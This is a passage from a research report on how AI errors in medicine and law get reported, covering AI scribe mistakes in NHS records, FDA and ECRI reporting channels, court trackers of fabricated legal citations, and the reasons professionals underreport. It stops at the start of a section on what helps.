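Patients have caught some errors that doctors missed. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began researching AI scribes after people told local branches that the scribes were putting errors in their records. It collected 44 accounts through an open survey, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, and published the findings in July 2026 as *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*

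Press coverage in August described several of the errors. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient received the opposite result. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which relays these cases from the Guardian, also reports that 27 different scribes are in use in England.

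One patient, who was also a health professional, found that her summary listed a diagnosis she did not have. The provider eventually corrected it, but told her it was a typo. If staff record AI failures as typos, people who later search the incident system for AI will not find them.

The 44 accounts cannot show how often scribes make mistakes, because people chose whether to respond and some wrote about consent or privacy instead. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. The poll suggests that reports from patients alone would not be enough, because nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the previous year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors may not have used one, but patients who do not know about the software are unlikely to report its errors as AI failures. Healthwatch wants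 regulators to say which body people should report such problems to.

Some failures become public only through the press. Fortune (2025) reported that false diagnoses from an AI tool had entered an NHS patient's record. The tool was in a low-risk category that requires a clinician to review the output before it enters the record, but the practice appeared not to have dealt with the errors in time. A detailed news story about one case cannot show whether other practices have seen the same fault.

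On 6 August 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, announced an inquiry into scribes in hospitals, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026). In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, HSSIB says that reporting routes are "not yet mature enough" to give confidence that anyone is identifying emerging risks. It will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm and who is accountable for their safety, and it expects to report in summer 2027. The inquiry concentrates on adult hospital care, so it may produce little evidence about the GP practices where scribes spread first.

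Reporting is similarly weak for older software. HSSIB's May 2026 investigation of electronic prescribing concluded that formal reporting routes did not reliably capture or share safety lessons, according to Bird & Bird. Adding questions about AI to the existing forms would not fix that.

### American reporting channels

The closest American model for a college is the Problem Reporting Network run by ECRI, an independent non-profit that evaluates medical technology. The network has taken confidential reports about devices and other health technology, free of charge, since 1972. In 2026 ECRI added an explicit route for AI errors, including those that a clinician catches before they affect a patient. Clinicians, hospitals and other providers can use it.

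ECRI's clinical and engineering experts sort each report by urgency and type, then investigate it, a step that NASA leaves to others. They tell the person who sent the report what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report that describes the problem and recommends ways to reduce the risk, and informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. ECRI cannot force a manufacturer to change a product, but a finding from its engineers should be harder to dismiss than one doctor's complaint.

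ECRI announced the change alongside a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed to be wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to show much about how often AI errs. The large share who were unsure is more informative, because a hospital would expect people in these jobs to know.

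Some hospital groups have tried to make AI failures easier to find in reports that staff already file. Duke Health, in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms and is adding a flag to its patient safety form so that staff can indicate whether an algorithm was involved. Clinical reviewers who understand AI help examine some of these events, and a separate inbox takes problems that do not affect safety. MedStar also lets staff report AI concerns through its existing system, but Ratwani called this a "weak solution" at a March 2026 event held by Duke Health and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy. Staff may notice a problem without ever connecting it to the algorithm, as Healthcare Innovation reports.

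A college would face the same difficulty. A reporting form with a checkbox for AI will capture errors that someone noticed while using the tool, but few that surface later. Ratwani's group therefore wants to test its AI tools repeatedly, as some hospitals already test prescribing software, rather than wait for staff to report errors.

### Reports to the US device regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain adverse events, and health professionals may report voluntarily. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, which covers some near misses. The database covers only medical devices, so the reporting duty doesn't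 apply to an AI scribe that isn't classed as one.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in its table the four largest product categories account for only 82%. Even if the lower figure is right, the reports contain very little information about hundreds of other devices.

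Babic and colleagues point out that the two products may have high counts because their manufacturers were more diligent about reporting, rather than because the products were unusually dangerous. The database also doesn't record how many times people used each device, so nobody can turn the counts into failure rates.

The reports also lack details that an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which matters for AI because a system can work well for one hospital's patients and poorly for another's. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with about 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. Only two reports recorded a death, and the text of both indicated no link between the death and the device.

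The FDA's reporting form suits some failures better than others. If a system misidentifies a microbe, a laboratory can check the result against another test and report a malfunction. But if a system performs slightly worse for one ethnic group, or gradually loses accuracy as a hospital's patients change, individual results may not look like malfunctions. A clinician who sees one patient at a time will rarely notice the problem, and the form has no obvious category for it.

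A larger study suggests that there are no reports for most AI devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices issued in 18 European countries. Only 52 devices appeared in MAUDE, and 826 appeared in neither source.

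Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, so about half of the recalled devices had no reports in the databases meant to reveal problems. Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer name, which could have missed some reports. A company may also find a fault through its own tests before any user does. But a regulator that took the absence of reports as evidence of safety would have been wrong about all 22.

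These findings apply only partly to AI scribes. About three-quarters of the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample were for radiology, where the software often gives a definite answer about an image. A scribe produces a page of prose, in which a missing instruction can be harder to spot than a wrong measurement. The database also receives so little about devices covered by a legal reporting duty that it is unlikely to receive more about software that isn't covered.

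### What medical colleges collect

Medical colleges already know that AI tools make such errors. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners in 2025, told Pulse that AI scribes can fabricate details and misread the nuance of a conversation. Her college was studying the problem with its informatics group and wanted more guidance from the government. A year later, the Royal College of Physicians called for continued oversight of scribes and for systems to detect harm. Neither college offered a reporting scheme of its own in these statements.

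The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects results from imaging software and information from radiologists' reports so that hospitals can monitor how the software performs. Because it includes routine results as well as errors, it can supply the denominator needed to calculate an error rate, which MAUDE lacks. It can also reveal a gradual decline in performance that no individual radiologist would notice. Its data cannot show which was right when the software and the radiologist disagree, and it depends on hospitals sending their data.

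For a scribe, the equivalent would be to compare each draft with the note the doctor signed. Many changes would be stylistic, and errors the doctor missed would not show up. But the comparison would still find a drug name that doctors repeatedly replaced with another, and doctors would not have to fill in a form. A college would need the supplier or the practices to provide the drafts, which contain confidential patient information.

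A reporting scheme would be easier for a college to start. In Britain, it would be most useful for near misses involving AI scribes that are not medical devices. Manufacturers have no duty to report these errors, the role of the Yellow Card scheme is unclear, and local incident reports may not be shared outside the health service. The Royal College of General Practitioners could accept reports about any scribe, whatever its manufacturer says it is for, and ask GPs to compare the reports across products.

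The college could send reports about scribes that are medical devices to the MHRA, and reports about other scribes to NHS England and the supplier. GPs could then report an error without having to work out the legal status of their software. The college could also tell them what happened next, as ECRI does. But it could not make a supplier reply, and another form would achieve little if GPs ignored it as they have largely ignored Yellow Card.

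## Where do AI errors seen by lawyers and courts go today?

British doctors can report AI failures in several places but seldom do. Lawyers have no comparable scheme, yet law has a fuller public record of one kind of AI failure, the fabricated citation. This is a reference to a nonexistent court decision or quotation, typically produced by a language model. If a lawyer files one and somebody notices, the judge may describe the error in a public written decision.

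The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York judge decided in June 2023. Two lawyers suing an airline over a client's injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

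### A record built from court decisions

One person, rather than a bar association, runs the main collection of these cases. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain.

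Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. As an exception, it also includes some cases in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. Each entry lists the court, the date, who used the AI, the tool if anyone named it, the type of error and the penalty. Many entries record only a warning.

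The count depends partly on how hard a few people search for cases. In a copy of the database from April 2026, Charlotin credited 17 of the 50 newest entries to other people or organisations, and 11 of those to a single contributor. Legal publishers provide a rough check on his total. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by early June the research service Lexis had put warnings on 889 American decisions that mention such citations, and its competitor Westlaw had put them on 797. Charlotin had 1,058 American cases at the time. The criteria differ, but the totals are close enough that his list is probably not badly inflated.

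Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a similar collection for the UK. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The other 18% are mixed or unclear.

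Lee warns that his list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. Entries are also not always separate judgments. The split does not show that people without lawyers make more errors than lawyers do, because he does not know how many filings each group made with AI.

### Are fabricated citations becoming rarer?

Charlotin's quarterly count of cases has fallen through 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, since a tool that looks up real decisions before it answers should invent fewer fake ones. Lee had expected the same improvement to end the problem by now, but wrote in October that he had been wrong.

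The latest counts will probably rise, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. His database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, and 150 more by 23 November. Only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries concerned earlier decisions. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, and late entries would have to nearly double that to match the third quarter. The fall is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than it looks now. It is also weak evidence about the newest models, because a court may rule on a filing months after the lawyer wrote it.

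Annual totals from the same database can give the opposite impression. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) described a rapid acceleration. By 27 July there had been 668 American cases in 2026, against 524 in all of 2025. Both figures are compatible with Charlotin's quarterly counts, which rose steeply up to early 2026 and then began to drop.

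Some lawyers suspect that subtler errors are taking the place of invented cases. In February, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points the client did not need to give up. Every case in such a brief can be real. A search will expose an invented case in seconds, but finding that a real case does not support the argument takes careful reading, and only a lawyer who knows the dispute would spot a needless concession.

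The database does not show this shift, at least up to April. *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* (Ham, 2026) reports that 611 of the 806 cases Charlotin had found by mid-January (76%) involved fabricated content. Among the 50 newest entries in the April copy, 43 (86%) did. But that sample is small and predates most of the decline, and judges can only write about errors that someone has noticed. If AI models stopped inventing cases and started misusing real ones, Charlotin's count would drop just as it would if the models had improved.

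Charlotin also told Robert that there are not many cases, "all things considered". Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented errors with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023 in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. That is one error for about every 42,000 cases. It is not an error rate for AI, because nobody knows in how many of those cases someone used AI, and the 955 are only the errors that a court caught and wrote about.

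### What the court record leaves out

Most of these decisions do not name the AI tool, so a developer who wanted to correct a model would learn little from them. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found the tool named in 34, of which ChatGPT accounted for 18. A year later Vaquill counted 587 such cases, of which 117 named a tool, a drop from 30% to 20%. In the April copy of the whole database, which includes people without lawyers, only two of the 50 newest entries named one.

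Most of the remaining entries say "implied" or "unidentified". Burton explains in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* that Charlotin uses "implied" when the court suspects AI but nobody has admitted using it. Even a named tool may not be enough to identify the source of an error, because ChatGPT has run on many different models since 2023 and a lawyer may use several products on one brief. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Fifth Circuit case that Vaquill describes, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors. It did not need to, because the lawyer was responsible for the brief.

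The record also omits errors that lawyers catch before filing. Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for decisions on a tenant's right to withhold rent. It lists five, but she can find only four, so she deletes the fifth and files the brief. No judge will write about the error, though she could report which tool she used and what she asked it.

Errors in advice and contracts are also unlikely to reach the record. A litigant's opponent has a strong reason to check every citation. In April 2026, for instance, the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for invented and misquoted cases that opposing lawyers had found. Clients rarely have anyone to check a letter of advice that way. If a model leaves a termination clause out of a contract, the parties may not notice until they have a dispute years later, when nobody remembers how the contract was drafted.

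Coverage is uneven even for court filings. Of the 889 decisions that Lexis had marked by June, 673 came from federal courts, though Hicks notes that the vast majority of American cases are in state courts. Federal dockets and filings are collected in one place, which makes errors in them easier to find. State courts may well have many more fabricated citations than the lists include.

Court records do, though, include errors that a professional body could not collect from its members. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves, out of a total of 1,492. These people belong to no bar association and may not know that a model's output was wrong until a judge tells them. Judges make such errors too, and Langham counted eight American cases from January 2025 through July 2026.

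### What bar bodies do with these cases

Bar bodies mostly hear of AI errors as complaints about lawyers, including referrals from courts. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court found in 2025 that nearly all the legal quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. It fined the lawyer $10,000 and referred the matter to the State Bar of California, which disciplines the state's lawyers. Most cases are not referred. By Langham's figures, American courts made 59 disciplinary referrals in 2025, against 208 cases involving lawyers, and 21 in the first seven months of 2026, against 256 cases. Some of the 2026 cases may still be referred.

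The other route is self-reporting. Ham explains that California lawyers must tell the State Bar about larger court sanctions against them, even if the court makes no referral. The threshold is $1,000. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that in September 2026 a Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer to pay $999.99 for filing several motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. The judge presumably chose the amount to spare the lawyer a report. The duty to report depends on the size of the fine, which reflects how seriously the judge took the lawyer's conduct, so two lawyers with the same error from the same software can have different reporting duties.

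In April 2026 the State Bar of California announced disciplinary charges against two lawyers and a settlement with a third over nonexistent or inaccurate citations. All three had relied on generative AI for their research, according to California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026). But Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the third lawyer denied that AI had caused the errors. She received a one-year suspension, of which 30 days took effect. The State Bar could discipline her without determining whether AI was the cause. The Daily Journal quoted the State Bar's chief prosecutor as saying that "attorneys remain fully responsible for verifying the accuracy of their work", whether they use traditional research or AI.

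Ham thinks the State Bar sees these cases as a form of misrepresentation, which could support a finding of moral turpitude if the lawyer was grossly negligent. Lawyers have had little success asking for gentler treatment. In July a State Bar judge explained that she had refused to send one lawyer's case to an alternative discipline programme because the lawyer had offered no grounds for it and she doubted there could be any, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*.

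Courts treat honesty after an error as a reason for leniency. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations. In June the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose its source. Vaquill quotes the court as saying that the two lawyers in that case might have received lesser penalties if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. If lawyers follow this instruction, more decisions should name the tool. The disclosure still goes only to the judge and the opponent, and only after a fabricated citation has been filed.

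The main national guidance also deals with the lawyer's conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary membership association, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It applies the profession's existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and candour towards the court, to generative AI (GAI). Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and cannot do, and must check its output. Those who manage a firm must set clear policies on using generative AI. The amount of checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to the passage Vaquill quotes.

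To follow that advice, a lawyer needs to know how often her tool gets a given task wrong, which she can seldom learn from her own cases. A 2025 academic study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those tools have changed since, so a lawyer cannot rely on the figures to decide how carefully to check one today. Pooled reports from practising lawyers would be more current, but the ABA's opinion does not set up any way to collect them.

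Holding lawyers responsible is reasonable because they sign the filing, they can look up every case in it, and a court cannot work if it has to distrust what they cite. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), which draws on 17 interviews with judges, lawyers and technology specialists, found that most of the legal experts saw no need for sweeping new rules because existing ones already cover AI. Thomson Reuters also sells Westlaw's AI research tools, so it has a commercial interest in a rule that makes the user responsible. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted to using one of those tools, CoCounsel, for a brief that contained invented material. The appeals court disqualified the lawyer, withheld payment for the work and made a referral to the bar. It also remarked that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

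California is revising its conduct rules for lawyers to address AI. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding AI guidance to the rules, including guidance on agents that carry out tasks on their own, according to a State Bar agenda paper. In a 2026 advisory to lawyers, the State Bar told supervisors to adopt policies, training and oversight. These measures may well keep errors from reaching a court, but they would also leave fewer traces of the failures that lawyers catch.

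### A proposal to count sanctions

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, wants Congress to require the Administrative Office of the US Courts to publish figures on sanctions and fee awards that result from the misuse of AI. He made the proposal in February in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026). The office already has to publish yearly statistics on certain sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, and Roberts argues that this has not interfered with judges' independence.

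Such figures would no longer depend on volunteers, and they would be more complete for federal courts than anything available now. Roberts wants to use them to find out whether AI errors cluster in particular courts or fields of law, whether orders to disclose AI use reduce these errors, and whether larger fines deter lawyers. These questions are all about lawyers and judges, and he does not ask for the name of the software. The figures would be aggregates and would leave out errors that drew only a warning. Those could be a large share, since Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Courts could easily add the tool and its version to the form, but judges would then have to ask about them.

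### What lawyers' own reports could add

No bar body in Britain or the United States appears to collect AI errors from its members to learn from them. The Maryland State Bar Association took all the figures in its July article from Charlotin instead of surveying its members. Lee's set of barristers, Doughty Street Chambers, comes closest to requesting such reports, by asking readers of its international tracker to send in cases. Charlotin makes a similar request. Both mainly want errors that have already come before a court.

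A bar association that asked for errors caught before filing would get different material. The lawyer with the tenancy case broke no rule, so she would have less to fear from reporting than one who had already misled a judge. She could remove anything that might identify her client and then report the tool, the question and the answer. The association could check her report more easily than a medical college could check one about a misheard drug name. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. A report that a model had misstated a real case would take longer to check, because a lawyer would have to read the decision, as the volunteer experts at CROSS read engineers' reports.

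Such reports would be harder to collect than aviation reports, most of which airlines forward in bulk. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Few of these firms are likely to have anyone whose job is to collect and report errors, so most reports would have to come from the busy lawyers who found the mistakes.

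## Why do professionals leave failures unreported?

Doctors and lawyers seldom report the AI failures they catch, and nobody appears to have measured what share goes unreported. Researchers have measured that share for the side effects of medicines and for harm in hospitals, by searching for the events and then checking how many had been reported.

### How much older schemes miss

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. They took or calculated each study's underreporting rate, which is the share of reportable reactions that never reach the reporting scheme. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions often went unreported too. In five general practice studies, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, while in five hospital studies the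 median for serious reactions was 95%.

Single studies vary more widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites Canadian research on toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national scheme. It also cites an Australian centre where staff had reported about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The 94% figure is therefore no guide to the exact rate for AI. A wrong drug name in a scribe's draft is easier to recognise than a side effect, which can look like a symptom of the disease. But many AI failures are near misses, which are easy to leave unreported.

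*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers harm of all kinds in hospitals. Reviewers identified harm to a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports. The reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harmful events. Hospital administrators said staff had not perceived another 61% as reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff commonly report but had not reported this time.

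HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the details. Of 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, the hospitals had missed 49%, and the office could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Severe events were no more likely to be in the records than temporary harm. The capture rate looks much higher than in 2012, but the later study also counted events that hospitals had found by other means. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%, so an increase in staff reports may explain little of the improvement.

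An event can go unreported for three reasons: nobody notices it, someone notices it but does not think it is reportable, or someone thinks it is reportable but still does not report it. The 2012 figures give a rough idea of how often the third happens. Staff reported 14 of every 39 events of a kind they would normally report, or about 36%. The figures do not separate the first two reasons, because an event that staff never noticed would also count as one they did not perceive as reportable.

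In a Finnish survey of health professionals, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 43 of the 55 respondents who had never reported a side effect said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one. Of the 77 who had reported at least once, only 39 said they always did. People probably overstate their diligence in such surveys, but the answers suggest that many non-reporters know of nothing to report, which a simpler form or a promise of immunity would not change.

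### Failures that nobody notices

AI scribes make many errors that doctors could notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two further reviews by models from different companies tried to refute each important finding. After this filter, 31.3% of the notes still contained at least one failure. The share was 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right. In a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the reviewer was.

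No clinician had corrected those notes, so the study does not show how many errors would have survived a doctor's review. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), collects published figures on how well people catch errors. In one experiment, physicians reviewing notes caught between a quarter and a third of the errors researchers had planted. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. But *For the record*, a review of speech software in dentistry and medicine, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

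Part of the difficulty is automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this bias in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures should not be read as rates for everyday practice, because it would be unusual for a real product to perform perfectly and then fail on 30% of cases.

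Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. All could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

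Errors that look well supported may be the hardest to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, showed them an AI system's answer with its sources, and let them change their minds. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But a physician who gave up a correct answer in this way would have had no reason to report the software, because she believed it had corrected her. The reports a scheme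 receives are therefore likely to overrepresent crude errors relative to plausible ones.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That percentage understates how often the pathologists gave way to wrong advice, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the figure for Chanda and colleagues' physicians would be only about 2% (17 of 736 decisions). When the software is usually right, its wrong answers spoil few decisions overall, even if people often give way to them.

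### Errors that do not seem worth reporting

In the 2025 hospital study, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm because they saw them as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. Health professionals hold similar beliefs about drug reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies and found that 56 mentioned a lack of knowledge, such as not recognising a reaction or believing that only serious or unexpected ones need reporting.

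Professionals may apply the same reasoning to AI errors, since every user has heard that language models make things up. A doctor may regard an invented detail as a known side effect of the technology, and a lawyer may think that reporting one more fake citation would teach nobody anything. Correcting a draft also feels like ordinary editing, since doctors have always fixed dictation slips and junior colleagues' shorthand, as The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* observes. The article says that speakers presenting a British scribe pilot in 55 practices gave an error rate of roughly one in ten, and that listeners found this reassuring until someone asked why nobody was reporting the errors. Both the figure and the exchange come only from an unnamed attendee, so neither is strong evidence.

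Clear examples of what to report would help. HHS OIG recommended a list of potentially reportable events in 2012, and in 2025 it was still asking federal agencies to agree on definitions of harm. For AI scribes, a college could start with a short list of errors, such as any wrong drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis, and leave out spelling and style.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Much of the evidence on why people withhold reports comes from García-Abeijon and colleagues. Their best-known percentages are shares of studies that mention a reason, not shares of professionals who hold it. They also give the average share of respondents who named each reason. This figure is more useful, and it is much lower for the reasons that most studies mention. The surveys have weaknesses. Pharmacists were the most studied group, about two-thirds of the studies came from Asia or Africa, and none described the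 people who did not respond. Respondents may also find it easier to cite lack of time than fear.

Lack of time is still a plausible reason. In the 55 studies that mentioned procrastination, lack of time or lack of interest, a third of respondents on average gave such an answer. Small obstacles matter too. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, a 2016 Ghanaian survey of 210 pharmacists, found that 66% blamed missing forms and 43% blamed workload. A useful AI report takes longer than ticking a box, because someone has to copy the draft, find the software version and remove the patient's details. If a doctor corrected three drafts a day and spent ten minutes reporting each one, she would lose half an hour, perhaps as much time as the AI scribe had saved her.

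Some people stop reporting because they never hear back. Only six of the 65 studies mentioned lack of feedback, but in those six, 29% of respondents cited it. They have some reason to doubt that reporting leads to action. Fierce Healthcare notes that hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured harm events with enough information to judge, and 11 of those investigations led to changes.

In the 22 studies that covered doubt about the cause, about a third of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. With medicines, a professional may not know whether the drug or the disease made the patient ill. With AI, professionals can often be sure the output is wrong but unsure whose fault it is. A doctor may wonder whether she mumbled the drug's name, and an engineer whether he asked a vague question. Respondents in other studies feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, and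 professionals who are not confident with software may fear this more.

Fear of a lawsuit was less common, at about 20% of respondents in 19 studies. AI may increase that fear. The Royal Australasian College of Physicians (RACP) warned in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (July 2026) that under current law physicians face a "significant risk" of being held primarily responsible when AI harms a patient. It called for insurance and contracts that divide liability fairly among developers, vendors, employers and clinicians. The RACP did not present cases in which physicians had been held liable, or evidence that the risk stops them from reporting. But worry about liability gives a doctor a reason to hesitate before reporting. If she reports that an AI scribe confuses drug names, continues to use it and later misses the same error, her report is proof that she knew about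 the problem.

The studies of medicines reveal little about fear of discipline, because a side effect usually does not mean the doctor did anything wrong. An AI error is different, because the professional is supposed to check the output. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried a scribe in a simulation expected to be individually responsible for reviewing, editing and approving every note. A doctor who reports an error in a note she signed is therefore admitting that she did not check it well enough, whereas reporting an error she caught before signing shows that she checked. A lawyer who signed a document containing an AI error may already face her bar's disciplinary process. Professionals thus have the most to lose by reporting the errors they missed, which are also the ones that would best show where human checking fails.

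Reporting is riskier still if the professional should not have been using the tool. The Royal College of Physicians' *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* (2026) describes a June 2025 survey in which 69% of 305 UK physicians said they used personal access to AI tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions. The college had emailed 18,808 members, so fewer than 2% answered this question, and those interested in AI were perhaps more likely to answer. Some employers may also allow personal access. If an employer does not, a physician who reports a dangerous answer reveals that she broke the rules, and perhaps that she typed in details about a patient. A scheme that asks for the employer's name, or sends every report through the employer, will probably receive few reports about these tools.

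Loyalty to an employer is harder to document. In the Ghanaian survey, 24% of pharmacists thought that fear of bad publicity for their own pharmacy contributed to underreporting, and only 9% mentioned harm to the drug's manufacturer. Many of those pharmacists may have been protecting their own business. A junior lawyer, by contrast, might worry more about annoying the senior partner who chose the firm's AI tool than about embarrassing the firm.

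### What has been shown to help

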